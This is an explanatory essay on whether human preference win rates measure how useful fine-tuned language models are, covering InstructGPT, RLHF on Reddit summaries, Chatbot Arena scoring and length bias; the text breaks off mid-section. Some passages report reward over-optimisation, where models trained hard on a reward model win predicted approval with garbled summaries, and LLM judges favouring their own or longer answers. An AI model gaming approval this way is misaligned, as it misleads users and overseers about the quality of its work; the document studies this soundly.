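# Do human preference win rates measure how useful a fine-tuned language model is?

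## What does a preference win rate measure, and what would usefulness be?

A preference win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people, or a program used in their place, choose one language model's answer over another's. It has become a standard way to evaluate chatbots because much of what people ask them for, such as a cover letter or a travel plan, has no single correct answer.

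*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that raters preferred the answers of a small model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback to those of a model over a hundred times larger without that training. It concluded from this that such training makes models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". Whether the raters' preference supports that conclusion depends on how their votes were produced.

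### From base model to assistant

A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it continues the text, which may or may not answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues picked an example to show the difference, in which someone asks what a list in a piece of code is for and GPT-3 produces four multiple-choice options.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on example answers that people wrote or chose. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this, and the model learned to respond to requests instead of continuing their text.

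The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. People rank several answers to the same prompt (OpenAI used four to nine, which gives 6 to 36 pairs), and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained to get higher scores. OpenAI added a penalty for straying too far from the SFT model, since a model can otherwise over-exploit quirks of the reward model. "Fine-tuned" or "aligned" covers models trained with SFT or RLHF. OpenAI called its RLHF models InstructGPT.

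### One comparison, from prompt to vote

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to judge answers to requests that customers had typed into its web interface. The contractors saw the text of each request and several answers, but not who had asked or what the answer was for. OpenAI told them to work out what the customer wanted and judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, with truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweighing helpfulness. By OpenAI's definition, a helpful answer should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task", and should not ramble. In borderline cases, contractors were told to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. They also scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and flagged faults such as invented facts.

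OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money. When contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that a rater who only reads a prompt may misjudge what its writer meant.

On a public chatbot arena, the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors have no marking scheme, but Arena's *How It Works* page now asks them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many strangers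 to grade by the same standard. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

The contractor has written criteria that the visitor lacks, but has to guess what the user wanted, which the visitor already knows. Both can judge the answer without using it for anything.

### From votes to scores

Evaluators commonly turn votes into a win rate by counting a tie as half a win for each model and discarding "both are bad" votes, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does in its analysis of Arena data. If 45 of 100 voters choose model A, 25 choose model B, 10 call a tie and 20 reject both, A's win rate is (45 + 5) / 80, or 62.5%.

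A win rate always has an opponent in it, so win rates against different opponents are not directly comparable. The Bradley–Terry model gets round this by giving each model one strength score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Rearranging the formula shows that a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of a win, P / (1 − P). Leaderboards usually rescale this difference to chess's Elo system, where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

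| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds (a − b) | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 71% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.90 | 156 |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.73 | 301 |
| 91% | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 400 |

The 71% and 85% rows are real results for the largest InstructGPT model, which beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. At high win rates, each additional percentage point adds more points on the scale, so the reported margin of three percentage points around 85% covers a range from about 263 to 346 points.

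Subtracting one model's score from another's on this scale predicts how often one would beat the other, even if no one has compared them directly. A lead of 301 points over plain GPT-3 and 156 over GPT-3 with examples implies that the examples are worth 145 points, so GPT-3 with them would beat GPT-3 without them about 70% of the time. Arena estimates all its scores together, using a logistic regression to find the scores that make the observed votes most probable. It used to calculate scores with the Elo system but switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. The regression can also include other terms, such as the difference in length between the answers, as LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained in *Does style matter?* in 2024.

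This convenience depends on the assumption that one number per model is enough. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the contests on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to leads of nearly 600 Elo points and about 20. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough figures, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. An overall score averages over such differences, so it depends on the mix of prompts people happened to send.

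### Who, or what, does the judging

A model's win rate also depends on who judges the answers. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b and had two graduate students re-judge the answers blind. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Arena's visitors had given GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the wins, while the students gave it 89.4% and 86.9%, and GPT-4 gave it 78.8%. In Elo points, its lead ranges from about 230 to 370 for the same answers. All four results put GPT-4-Turbo ahead, which is reassuring if only the ranking matters, but the spread makes the size of the lead less reliable as a measure.

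Paid raters follow instructions, so their votes partly reflect the views of whoever wrote those instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Changing the priorities would probably change some votes. Arena voters use their own criteria. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, whose prompts may differ from those of, say, an accounts department.

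Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in products let users rate one answer at a time while they are using it. Arena has moved toward this approach for AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with software tools. Its agent leaderboard drops paired votes and uses approve and disapprove buttons, praise and complaints in users' messages, whether the agent acts on corrections, and errors in its tool use. Users have often seen whether the result works by the time they give feedback. But they have no second answer on the screen to compare it with, and they press the buttons only when they feel like it.

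An LLM judge is a language model that compares the answers in place of a person. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that human judgments are expensive and that a judge model approximates them at lower cost. In the battles above, GPT-4 agreed with Arena's visitors 75.6% of the time, which is within the range for the graduate students. But judge models have their own biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that they choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do. LLM judges are also usually tested on how well they match human votes, so a judge that passes is a cheap source of human-like votes, with whatever faults human votes have.

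### What a win rate leaves out

A vote for one model's answer doesn't record how much better that answer was. A model that is slightly better than its rival on every prompt wins 100% of the time if every rater notices the difference. A model that is far better on one prompt in five and indistinguishable on the rest wins only 60%, with ties counted as half, yet it may well be more useful. Some evaluation tools, including one from NVIDIA, let raters mark a strong preference as well as a plain one. But most published win rates come from simple choices, and a big Elo gap means that people consistently prefer one model, even if the differences are small.

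A win rate also doesn't show whether either answer was good enough to use. In the example above, if 60 of the 100 voters had rejected both answers and the rest had split in the same proportions, A's win rate would still be 62.5%. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a simple model of this. A voter rejects both answers if the perceived quality of the better one is below the voter's threshold, and otherwise votes for the better one.

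Chen and colleagues then looked at 1.26 million Arena votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change over the period. Among fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. So people grew steadily less satisfied with the same models, while the win rates hardly changed. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people raised their standards or looked more closely. The result arguably favours win rates, since they remained stable as satisfaction fell. It also means that the same win rate can occur at quite different levels of satisfaction.

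A win rate also leaves out running costs and reading time. A voter on a free site pays for neither answer, and someone comparing two long replies need not read both to the end. Ignoring running costs puts small models at a disadvantage because they are cheaper to run, but ignoring reading time helps them if fine-tuning has made their answers longer.

### Four meanings of "useful"

Here, usefulness means how far an answer helps a person achieve their goal, which includes being correct and worth the time spent on it. People use the word for four different things. Someone might, for example, ask for a spreadsheet formula that picks out overdue invoices.

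The first is immediate approval. They like the look of the reply, and a preference vote records this directly. The second is correctness, meaning that the formula works as described. The third is success at the task. A correct formula can still fail if it doesn't run in their spreadsheet program or if they needed the invoices sorted by client. The fourth is benefit after time and cost. Even if the right customers got their reminders, reading, testing and repairing the formula may have taken longer than going down the list by hand.

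Arena already treats approval and correctness as separate quantities. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with checks on the factual claims in the answers, weighting the checks at 25% by default. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

If users vote as soon as they receive a response, they haven't yet checked the result, so they can approve of work that failed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users of varied backgrounds, simulated by a language model. When an agent failed a task that required an action, the simulated users rated their satisfaction at 3.55 out of 5 after the agent reported back, and at 2.39 after they checked the result. This drop somewhat overstates the problem, because in some cases the user had asked only for a draft and the check counted the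 agent as failing for rightly stopping there. Simulated ratings are also weak evidence of how real users would react.

In tests of voice assistants in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), however, the share of task steps that a model completed correlated strongly with its users' overall satisfaction (0.87). The two measures disagreed about models with similar results. For example, one model completed 64.1% of the steps and scored 4.27 for satisfaction on a six-point scale, while another completed 61.2% and scored 4.43. Satisfaction may therefore distinguish good assistants from bad ones quite well but be unreliable for comparing similar ones.

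Similarly, the model that succeeds most often may not provide the most net benefit. The benchmark *RideWay* (2026) scores agents on both whether they finish the job and how little effort they demand. Of 24 models, the one with the highest success rate, 87.4%, ranked tenth on efficiency, mainly because it made too many tool calls, though adjacent efficiency ranks are within the margin of error.

A win rate measures approval, which people use as a proxy for correctness, success and net benefit. A higher win rate should imply more of these when raters can perceive them and little else sways their votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that raters may not be judging the same thing. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something they can act on. Averaging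 their votes gives a precise number, but nobody has defined the quantity it measures.

RLHF gives a further reason to doubt that approval is a good proxy for usefulness. It trains a model to raise a prediction of raters' approval, and real improvement is only one way to do that. The reward model even has the Bradley–Terry form, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. When a small fine-tuned model is compared with a large base model, only the fine-tuned model has been trained to win approval, so a link between approval and usefulness that holds among base models might not hold in that comparison.

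A preference win rate might still measure usefulness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse answers probably reflect stable preferences, and their data on inconsistent raters concern value-laden questions such as harm. A rater needs no special expertise to see that a base model hasn't answered a question about code when it responds with four multiple-choice options.

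## What did the studies find that preferred small tuned models to much larger ones?

Two OpenAI studies, from 2020 and 2022, started the argument that a little training on human preferences can improve a language model more than a large increase in size. Their models are long obsolete, so the results provide little direct evidence about current assistants. But later claims for small tuned models follow the same pattern, and the strength of the evidence for each claim depends on what the larger model was and how it got its score.

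### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Some Reddit users end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

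The supervised models in the study learned to reproduce summaries written by Reddit users. The human-feedback models started as supervised models and then went through RLHF, using a reward model trained on contractors' choices between pairs of summaries. The human-feedback models had either 1.3 billion (1.3B) or 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest supervised model had about ten times as many parameters as the 1.3B human-feedback model.

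Contractors compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the poster had written. They preferred the 1.3B human-feedback model's summary 61% of the time and the 12B supervised model's 43% of the time. OpenAI announced this as a 1.3B model outperforming a 12B one. Both percentages come from comparisons with the posters' summaries, but applying the Bradley–Terry formula to them gives the small model a lead of 127 Elo points, which predicts that it would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the 12B model. Contractors preferred the 6.7B human-feedback model's summary to the poster's about 70% of the time, so size still helped among models trained on human feedback.

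OpenAI was careful with its raters because contractors in an earlier project had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average. It hired about 80 people and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. During their training, it told them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why, and it later dismissed the weakest raters. Before seeing the post, contractors collecting training data wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. Raters mainly judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

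This is a favourable case for treating preference as a sign of usefulness, because a summary has one purpose and the rater can check it against the post. When contractors scored summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, the human-feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7B human-feedback model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by Reddit users. It also did almost as well on news articles as a model of the same size that OpenAI had fine-tuned on news summaries, even though it had been fine-tuned only on Reddit posts and its summaries were about half as long.

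### What the larger summariser was up against

The win over the 12B model is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI had trained that model to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote at the end of their posts, then tested it against Reddit users' summaries. Extra parameters help a model imitate those summaries more closely, but even a perfect imitator would win only about half the time. The human-feedback models were trained to write summaries that OpenAI's contractors would prefer, and OpenAI's contractors also judged the test.

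Far more paid work also went into the human-feedback models. Contractors spent thousands of hours on the training data, and OpenAI released 64,832 of their comparisons. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written without pay. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have had contractors spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, then trained a supervised model on those. They skipped this because of the cost.

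The small model may have won because learning from comparisons is a better method than learning from examples, or because carefully supervised contractors are a better source of data than Reddit. Differences in summary length also explain about a third of the gap between the human-feedback and supervised models at 6.7B parameters.

Even human-written summaries can be easy to beat. In a side test on news articles, contractors preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, which came from the highlights on the news site. The researchers suspected a mistake and went through 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, the contractor had strongly preferred the opening sentences, mostly for good reasons. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, since the site's editors often wrote highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten of the 20 contained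 information that wasn't in the article.

The study also found that a model can be trained too hard on predicted approval. OpenAI trained a series of models to optimize the reward model's score more and more aggressively. People liked the summaries better at first and then worse, until higher predicted scores went with lower human ratings. For a post in which a man asked Reddit if 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, an over-trained model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The published win rates don't have this problem in such a crude form, because they come from human raters and from models trained with a penalty against straying this far.

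### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested models on the varied prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, instead of on one narrow task. This time, the large model that lost had not been fine-tuned.

The InstructGPT researchers used GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. At each size, contractors judged plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a prompt that included worked examples, an SFT model, and models trained with RLHF. The RLHF models called InstructGPT also kept training on some of GPT-3's original training text, to limit the damage to their other abilities. To find the prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers competed, each spending an hour looking for text that would get it to follow instructions. The winning text was the one whose answers the reward model scored highest.

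OpenAI then compared each version with the 175B SFT model, chosen as the common baseline because that model performed near the middle of the range. The requests came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3B parameters, to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Ouyang and colleagues show this in a chart of win rates against the 175B SFT model, but they don't give a percentage in the text for the small model against GPT-3. The small model comes out ahead on this chart if its win rate against the SFT model is higher than GPT-3's, even if that rate is below 50%.

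The percentages they do give are for the 175B models:

| Opponent of the 175B InstructGPT (all 175B) | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. The results for models trained on them allow a rough check on comparisons made through a third model. The FLAN model won 29.8% of the time against the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the SFT model, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that it would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88%. In direct comparisons, it won 78% and 79%. The indirect estimates get the order right but exaggerate the gap. The 1.3B model's lead over GPT-3 may therefore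 be real but smaller than the chart suggests, and the 67% worked out above for the Reddit summaries may also be too high.

### Would other raters and other prompts give the same result?

InstructGPT was trained to please about 40 contractors, and other people might not share their preferences. To test this, OpenAI used the same agencies to hire a second group of contractors, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So the result doesn't come from the quirks of a few individuals, but contractors hired through the same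 agencies for the same job don't represent users in general.

The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT. Customers had sent them to an earlier InstructGPT model and so tended to write instructions, which GPT-3 had no special training to follow. Ouyang and colleagues say that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of those are texts to continue, such as the opening of a story or an unfinished list of baby names, which are the prompts that suit a base model best. The larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse, but the results did not change significantly, so the phrasing of the prompts is unlikely to explain most of GPT-3's defeat.

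Contractors also rated specific qualities of each answer. They judged that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3, and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on text the customer had supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

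These ratings measure usefulness more directly than preferences do, because an answer that ignores the task or invents the contents of a document has failed, however well it reads. But they are averages over the three model sizes, so they don't show that the 1.3B InstructGPT invented less than the 175B GPT-3. On a separate test of truthfulness, the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than plain GPT-3 of the same size.

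### What the customers wanted

Nearly half of the requests (45.6%) asked the model to generate text, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Another 11.2% asked for ideas, 8.4% were chat and 6.6% asked for a rewrite. Only 15% were questions, including those about a text the customer had supplied. These shares are for the requests used for the reward model, and the test requests came from the same source.

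A contractor can easily see whether a story has a bear in it and which of two stories is more fun to read. If the requests had been about tax law, a large model's extra knowledge might have mattered more. Ouyang and colleagues use the mix of requests to explain why the FLAN and T0 models lost. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. InstructGPT was trained on requests like those in the test, so its win rate partly measures how well its training matched what they ask for. This helps those customers but may not help with other people's work.

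The votes came from contractors rather than customers, and OpenAI asked the contractors to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear and, in general, those they lacked the expertise to judge. This probably made the votes more reliable, but it also removed some of the cases in which a rater is most likely to prefer a wrong answer. At first OpenAI also had them mark answers as potentially harmful, but it stopped because this required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. Judging whether an answer would be useful to a customer involves some of the same speculation.

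The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Their requests came from OpenAI's Playground, a page for trying out models, not from the customers' finished products.

### The economic argument

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining figure. Ouyang and colleagues inferred from this small share, and from their claim about a 100-fold increase in size, that spending on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than spending on training larger ones.

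In one version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues add that this holds at least for their customers' mix of language tasks, but they omit that qualification from the version published at the NeurIPS conference. OpenAI had already called its method more cost-effective than scaling up when it announced the Reddit results, though only for specific tasks. It also noted that RLHF on the 6.7B model had taken about 320 GPU-days.

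There is little doubt that tuning the 175B model was cheap compared with pretraining it. The figures cover computation and not wages, but Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and experimental runs also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. It is less clear that the same percentage applies to the small model. If pretraining compute rises in proportion to size, a 1.3B model needs only about 27 petaflop/s-days. But OpenAI tuned InstructGPT at every size using a 6B reward model and a second 6B model that estimated how much reward to expect. Both were much larger than the 1.3B model, so tuning it probably took well over 2% of its pretraining compute. Customers don't pay to run the 6B models when they use the finished model, which is still over 100 times smaller than GPT-3.

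The comparison with a 100-fold size increase is weaker because it depends on how much size helps an untuned model. Suppose tuning raises a model's log-odds of winning by 1. If making the base model ten times larger raises them by 0.5, tuning helps as much as two such steps, or a 100-fold increase. If each step adds only 0.1, the same tuning helps as much as ten steps, or a ten-billion-fold increase. A huge multiple can therefore mean that tuning helps a lot or that size helps very little on this measure. Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by saying that extra size alone doesn't teach a model to do what its user wants, which suggests that the small benefit of size explains at least part of the multiple.

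OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to bring out through prompts alone. Its reasoning is that tuning uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, too little to teach a model much that is new. The question about code that GPT-3 answered with four multiple-choice options fits this account, since GPT-3 answers it properly about half the time. On this view, a small tuned model can win because it reliably attempts the task, while a large base model often doesn't. That helps someone who wants a request answered, but it doesn't mean that the small model knows as much or reasons as well as the large one.

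Benchmark scores also suggest that a little training can replace a good deal of computation, but usually with smaller multiples. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques applied after pretraining, including fine-tuning, better prompts and the use of tools. They estimated how much extra training computation would have improved benchmark scores by the same amount. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. These multiples measure computation, not model size, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 100, but they are based on benchmark performance instead of votes.

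### Later claims for small models

Chatbot Arena soon produced similar results with public voters. In Chiang and colleagues' first table, published in May 2023, Meta's base model LLaMA-13B had 932 Elo points. ChatGLM-6B, a tuned model with less than half as many parameters, had 985, and FastChat-T5-3B, a tuned model with less than a quarter as many, had 951. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, had 1,169. Its 237-point lead over LLaMA-13B implies that it would beat that model about 80% of the time.

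A copy of the November 2023 leaderboard on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and data, also lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Model | Type | Elo points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | tuned | 877 | 36.1% |
| FastChat-T5-3B | tuned | 869 | 47.7% |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | tuned | 839 | 24.4% |
| Dolly-V2-12B | tuned | 817 | 25.7% |
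| LLaMA-13B | base | 795 | 47.0% |

StableLM and Dolly did about as well as random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Voters still ranked both above LLaMA-13B, which got nearly half the questions right. MMLU somewhat favors the base model, because testers usually put worked examples in the prompt, while an arena visitor just types a question. Even so, voters can prefer a tuned model that knows much less than a base model.

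Small models can also win when both models are fine-tuned. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) tested a family of tuned models called Tülu. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred a 7B version trained partly on answers written by other AI models to a 65B version trained only on human-written data. But they found that the 65B model more often gave an acceptable answer, if not an especially good one. When both sizes had the same training data, the 65B model did better on every evaluation. The small model's win therefore reflects the difference in data, as the Reddit result might.

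Developers now often compare their tuned models with other tuned models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), for example, compares the 72B Qwen2 assistant with its predecessor and with tuned models from Mistral and Meta. These models are harder to beat than GPT-3 because they have also learned to answer requests. A win rate against them doesn't measure the benefit of tuning over no tuning.

Researchers still publish comparisons with base models, and two from 2025 and 2026 score the answers instead of asking for preferences. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world statistical distributions and found that tuned models did at least as well as their base versions in every model family. Tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks, but it made a few results worse.

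*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that the benefit of tuning in mathematics depended on the model's size. Tuning raised a 3B Llama model from 29.0% to 67.2% on Math-500, a set of harder problems. Among models above about 70B, the base versions were competitive on Math-500 and ahead on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the 70B Llama 3 scored 95.4% without tuning and 91.5% with it. But these scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right, and the GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples. Someone who asks once, without examples, could still get better answers from the tuned model.

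## Do people prefer longer answers because they are longer?

Raters choose the longer of two answers more than half the time, and fine-tuning usually makes a model's answers longer. Length therefore contributes to many tuned models' win rates. In OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries, it accounted for about a third of one gain. Whether this reflects usefulness depends on why raters choose longer answers.

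People may prefer longer answers because those answers contain more of what they want. For example, someone who asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper is better off if the answer adds that hot water will shrink the wool. Alternatively, length itself may impress people, in which case they would be just as pleased if the extra text were irrelevant. These explanations can be hard to separate in practice, because a rater in a hurry may treat length as a sign of thoroughness, and longer answers often are more thorough.

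People may prefer longer answers for their length or for the content the extra words add. Either would make longer answers win more often, so a better test than counting their wins is to vary length and content separately. If length impresses people, padding an answer should gain votes and trimming it should lose them. If content matters, padding should lose votes, and the value of 100 extra words should depend on what they contain.

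### What longer news summaries gained

When OpenAI's contractors scored news summaries from 1 to 7, the articles' first three sentences, used as summaries, averaged 6.23, and the reference summaries averaged 5.54. But the opening sentences were also about 50% longer, at 475 characters compared with 314. Stiennon and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate that the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 if they had been as short as the reference summaries. On that estimate, length accounts for about four fifths of the difference in scores.

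The share of the gap that length explains depends on how much an extra 100 characters raises the score. The estimate matches the rate among the openings, where longer ones scored 0.34 points higher per 100 characters. Among reference summaries, the difference was only 0.14 points per 100 characters. At that rate, extending the reference summaries to 475 characters would raise their score to about 5.77 and close a third of the gap.

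The rates for other systems vary even more:

| Source of the summaries | Average characters | Score (1–7) | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B base model | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| 1.3B human-feedback model | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| 6.7B human-feedback model | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
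| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

If raters cared only about length, an extra 100 characters should raise a summary's score by about the same amount regardless of its source. Diminishing returns explain some of the variation, since a 170-character summary usually leaves out more than a 314-character one. But extra length raised the scores of the base model's summaries only a little, even though they were the shortest in the table. T5's summaries also scored 0.38 points higher than the reference summaries at almost the same length. Both results suggest that raters cared about content.

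The rates are rough, however. They come from comparing long and short summaries of different articles, not from lengthening the same summary. For the systems that wrote shorter summaries, the standard deviation in length was only 30 or 40 characters, so a gain per 100 characters extrapolates well beyond most of the data.

The contractors' explanations are more direct evidence that they were not just impressed by length. In the 20 checked comparisons where a contractor strongly preferred the opening sentences, the contractor usually complained that the reference summary missed a key point or included a fact that wasn't in the article. Leaving out those 20 would raise the reference summaries' relative score by about half a point, most of the 0.69-point gap. This overstates their effect somewhat, because it leaves in seven comparisons where contractors preferred the reference summary just as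 strongly.

### Edits that shorten and edits that lengthen

Stiennon and colleagues also asked contractors to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other contractors then compared the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. They preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when the edit lengthened the summary, and 76.2% of the time when the edit shortened it.

The raters accepted three quarters of the shorter versions, whereas raters who cared only about length would have rejected nearly all of them. The 12-point gap may reflect some preference for length. It may also mean that the longer edits were bigger improvements, since adding a missing fact usually helps more than cutting an unnecessary phrase. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so people trying to improve these summaries mostly added to them.

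OpenAI's reward models scored the same edits, which removes this uncertainty about how good the edits were. The 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher for 89.2% of the lengthening edits, about the same as the human raters, but for only 66.0% of the shortening ones. This 23-point gap is almost twice the human one, so the reward model, which was trained on human choices, favored length more strongly than the humans did.

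### How strong the human preference is

Researchers who have measured the human tendency to choose longer answers have usually found it to be mild. Always picking the longer summary of a Reddit post would have matched the choices of OpenAI's contractors 54% to 57% of the time, depending on which model wrote the summaries. Pairs of contractors agreed with each other 60% to 71% of the time. The summaries were all short, which limited how much length could matter.

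*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar figure, 55.7%, for WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between paragraph-length answers to general questions. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published for training helpful and harmless assistants. The preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Giving a reward model the length of each response as an input raised its accuracy at predicting the choices from 72% to 75%. Giving it a measure of each response's toxicity helped more, raising accuracy to 78%.

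The preference was stronger in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, where human annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary, and explained in writing their separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Raters working this carefully are unlikely to have been reacting mainly to how long the answers looked.

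The twelve LLM judges in the study chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and ten of the twelve chose it more often than the humans did. For overall quality, judges and humans barely differed when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than the humans did. So an LLM judge may be a fair substitute for human raters when answers are similar in length, but a poor one when one model's answers are much longer than the other's, as can happen when a small tuned model is compared with a large base model.

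The judges' extra preference for longer answers was largest for naturalness, or which answer sounded more human (6.5 points), and smallest for relevance (1.4 points). It was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but slightly below zero in Hindi and Yoruba. In Hindi, the human annotators also strongly favored longer answers. Most languages had 200 comparisons or fewer, and the English set used different models and more kinds of task, so these differences may not be due to language. Mikhailov and colleagues also caution that length and content varied together, so their figures don't isolate the effect of wordiness.

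### More words or more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

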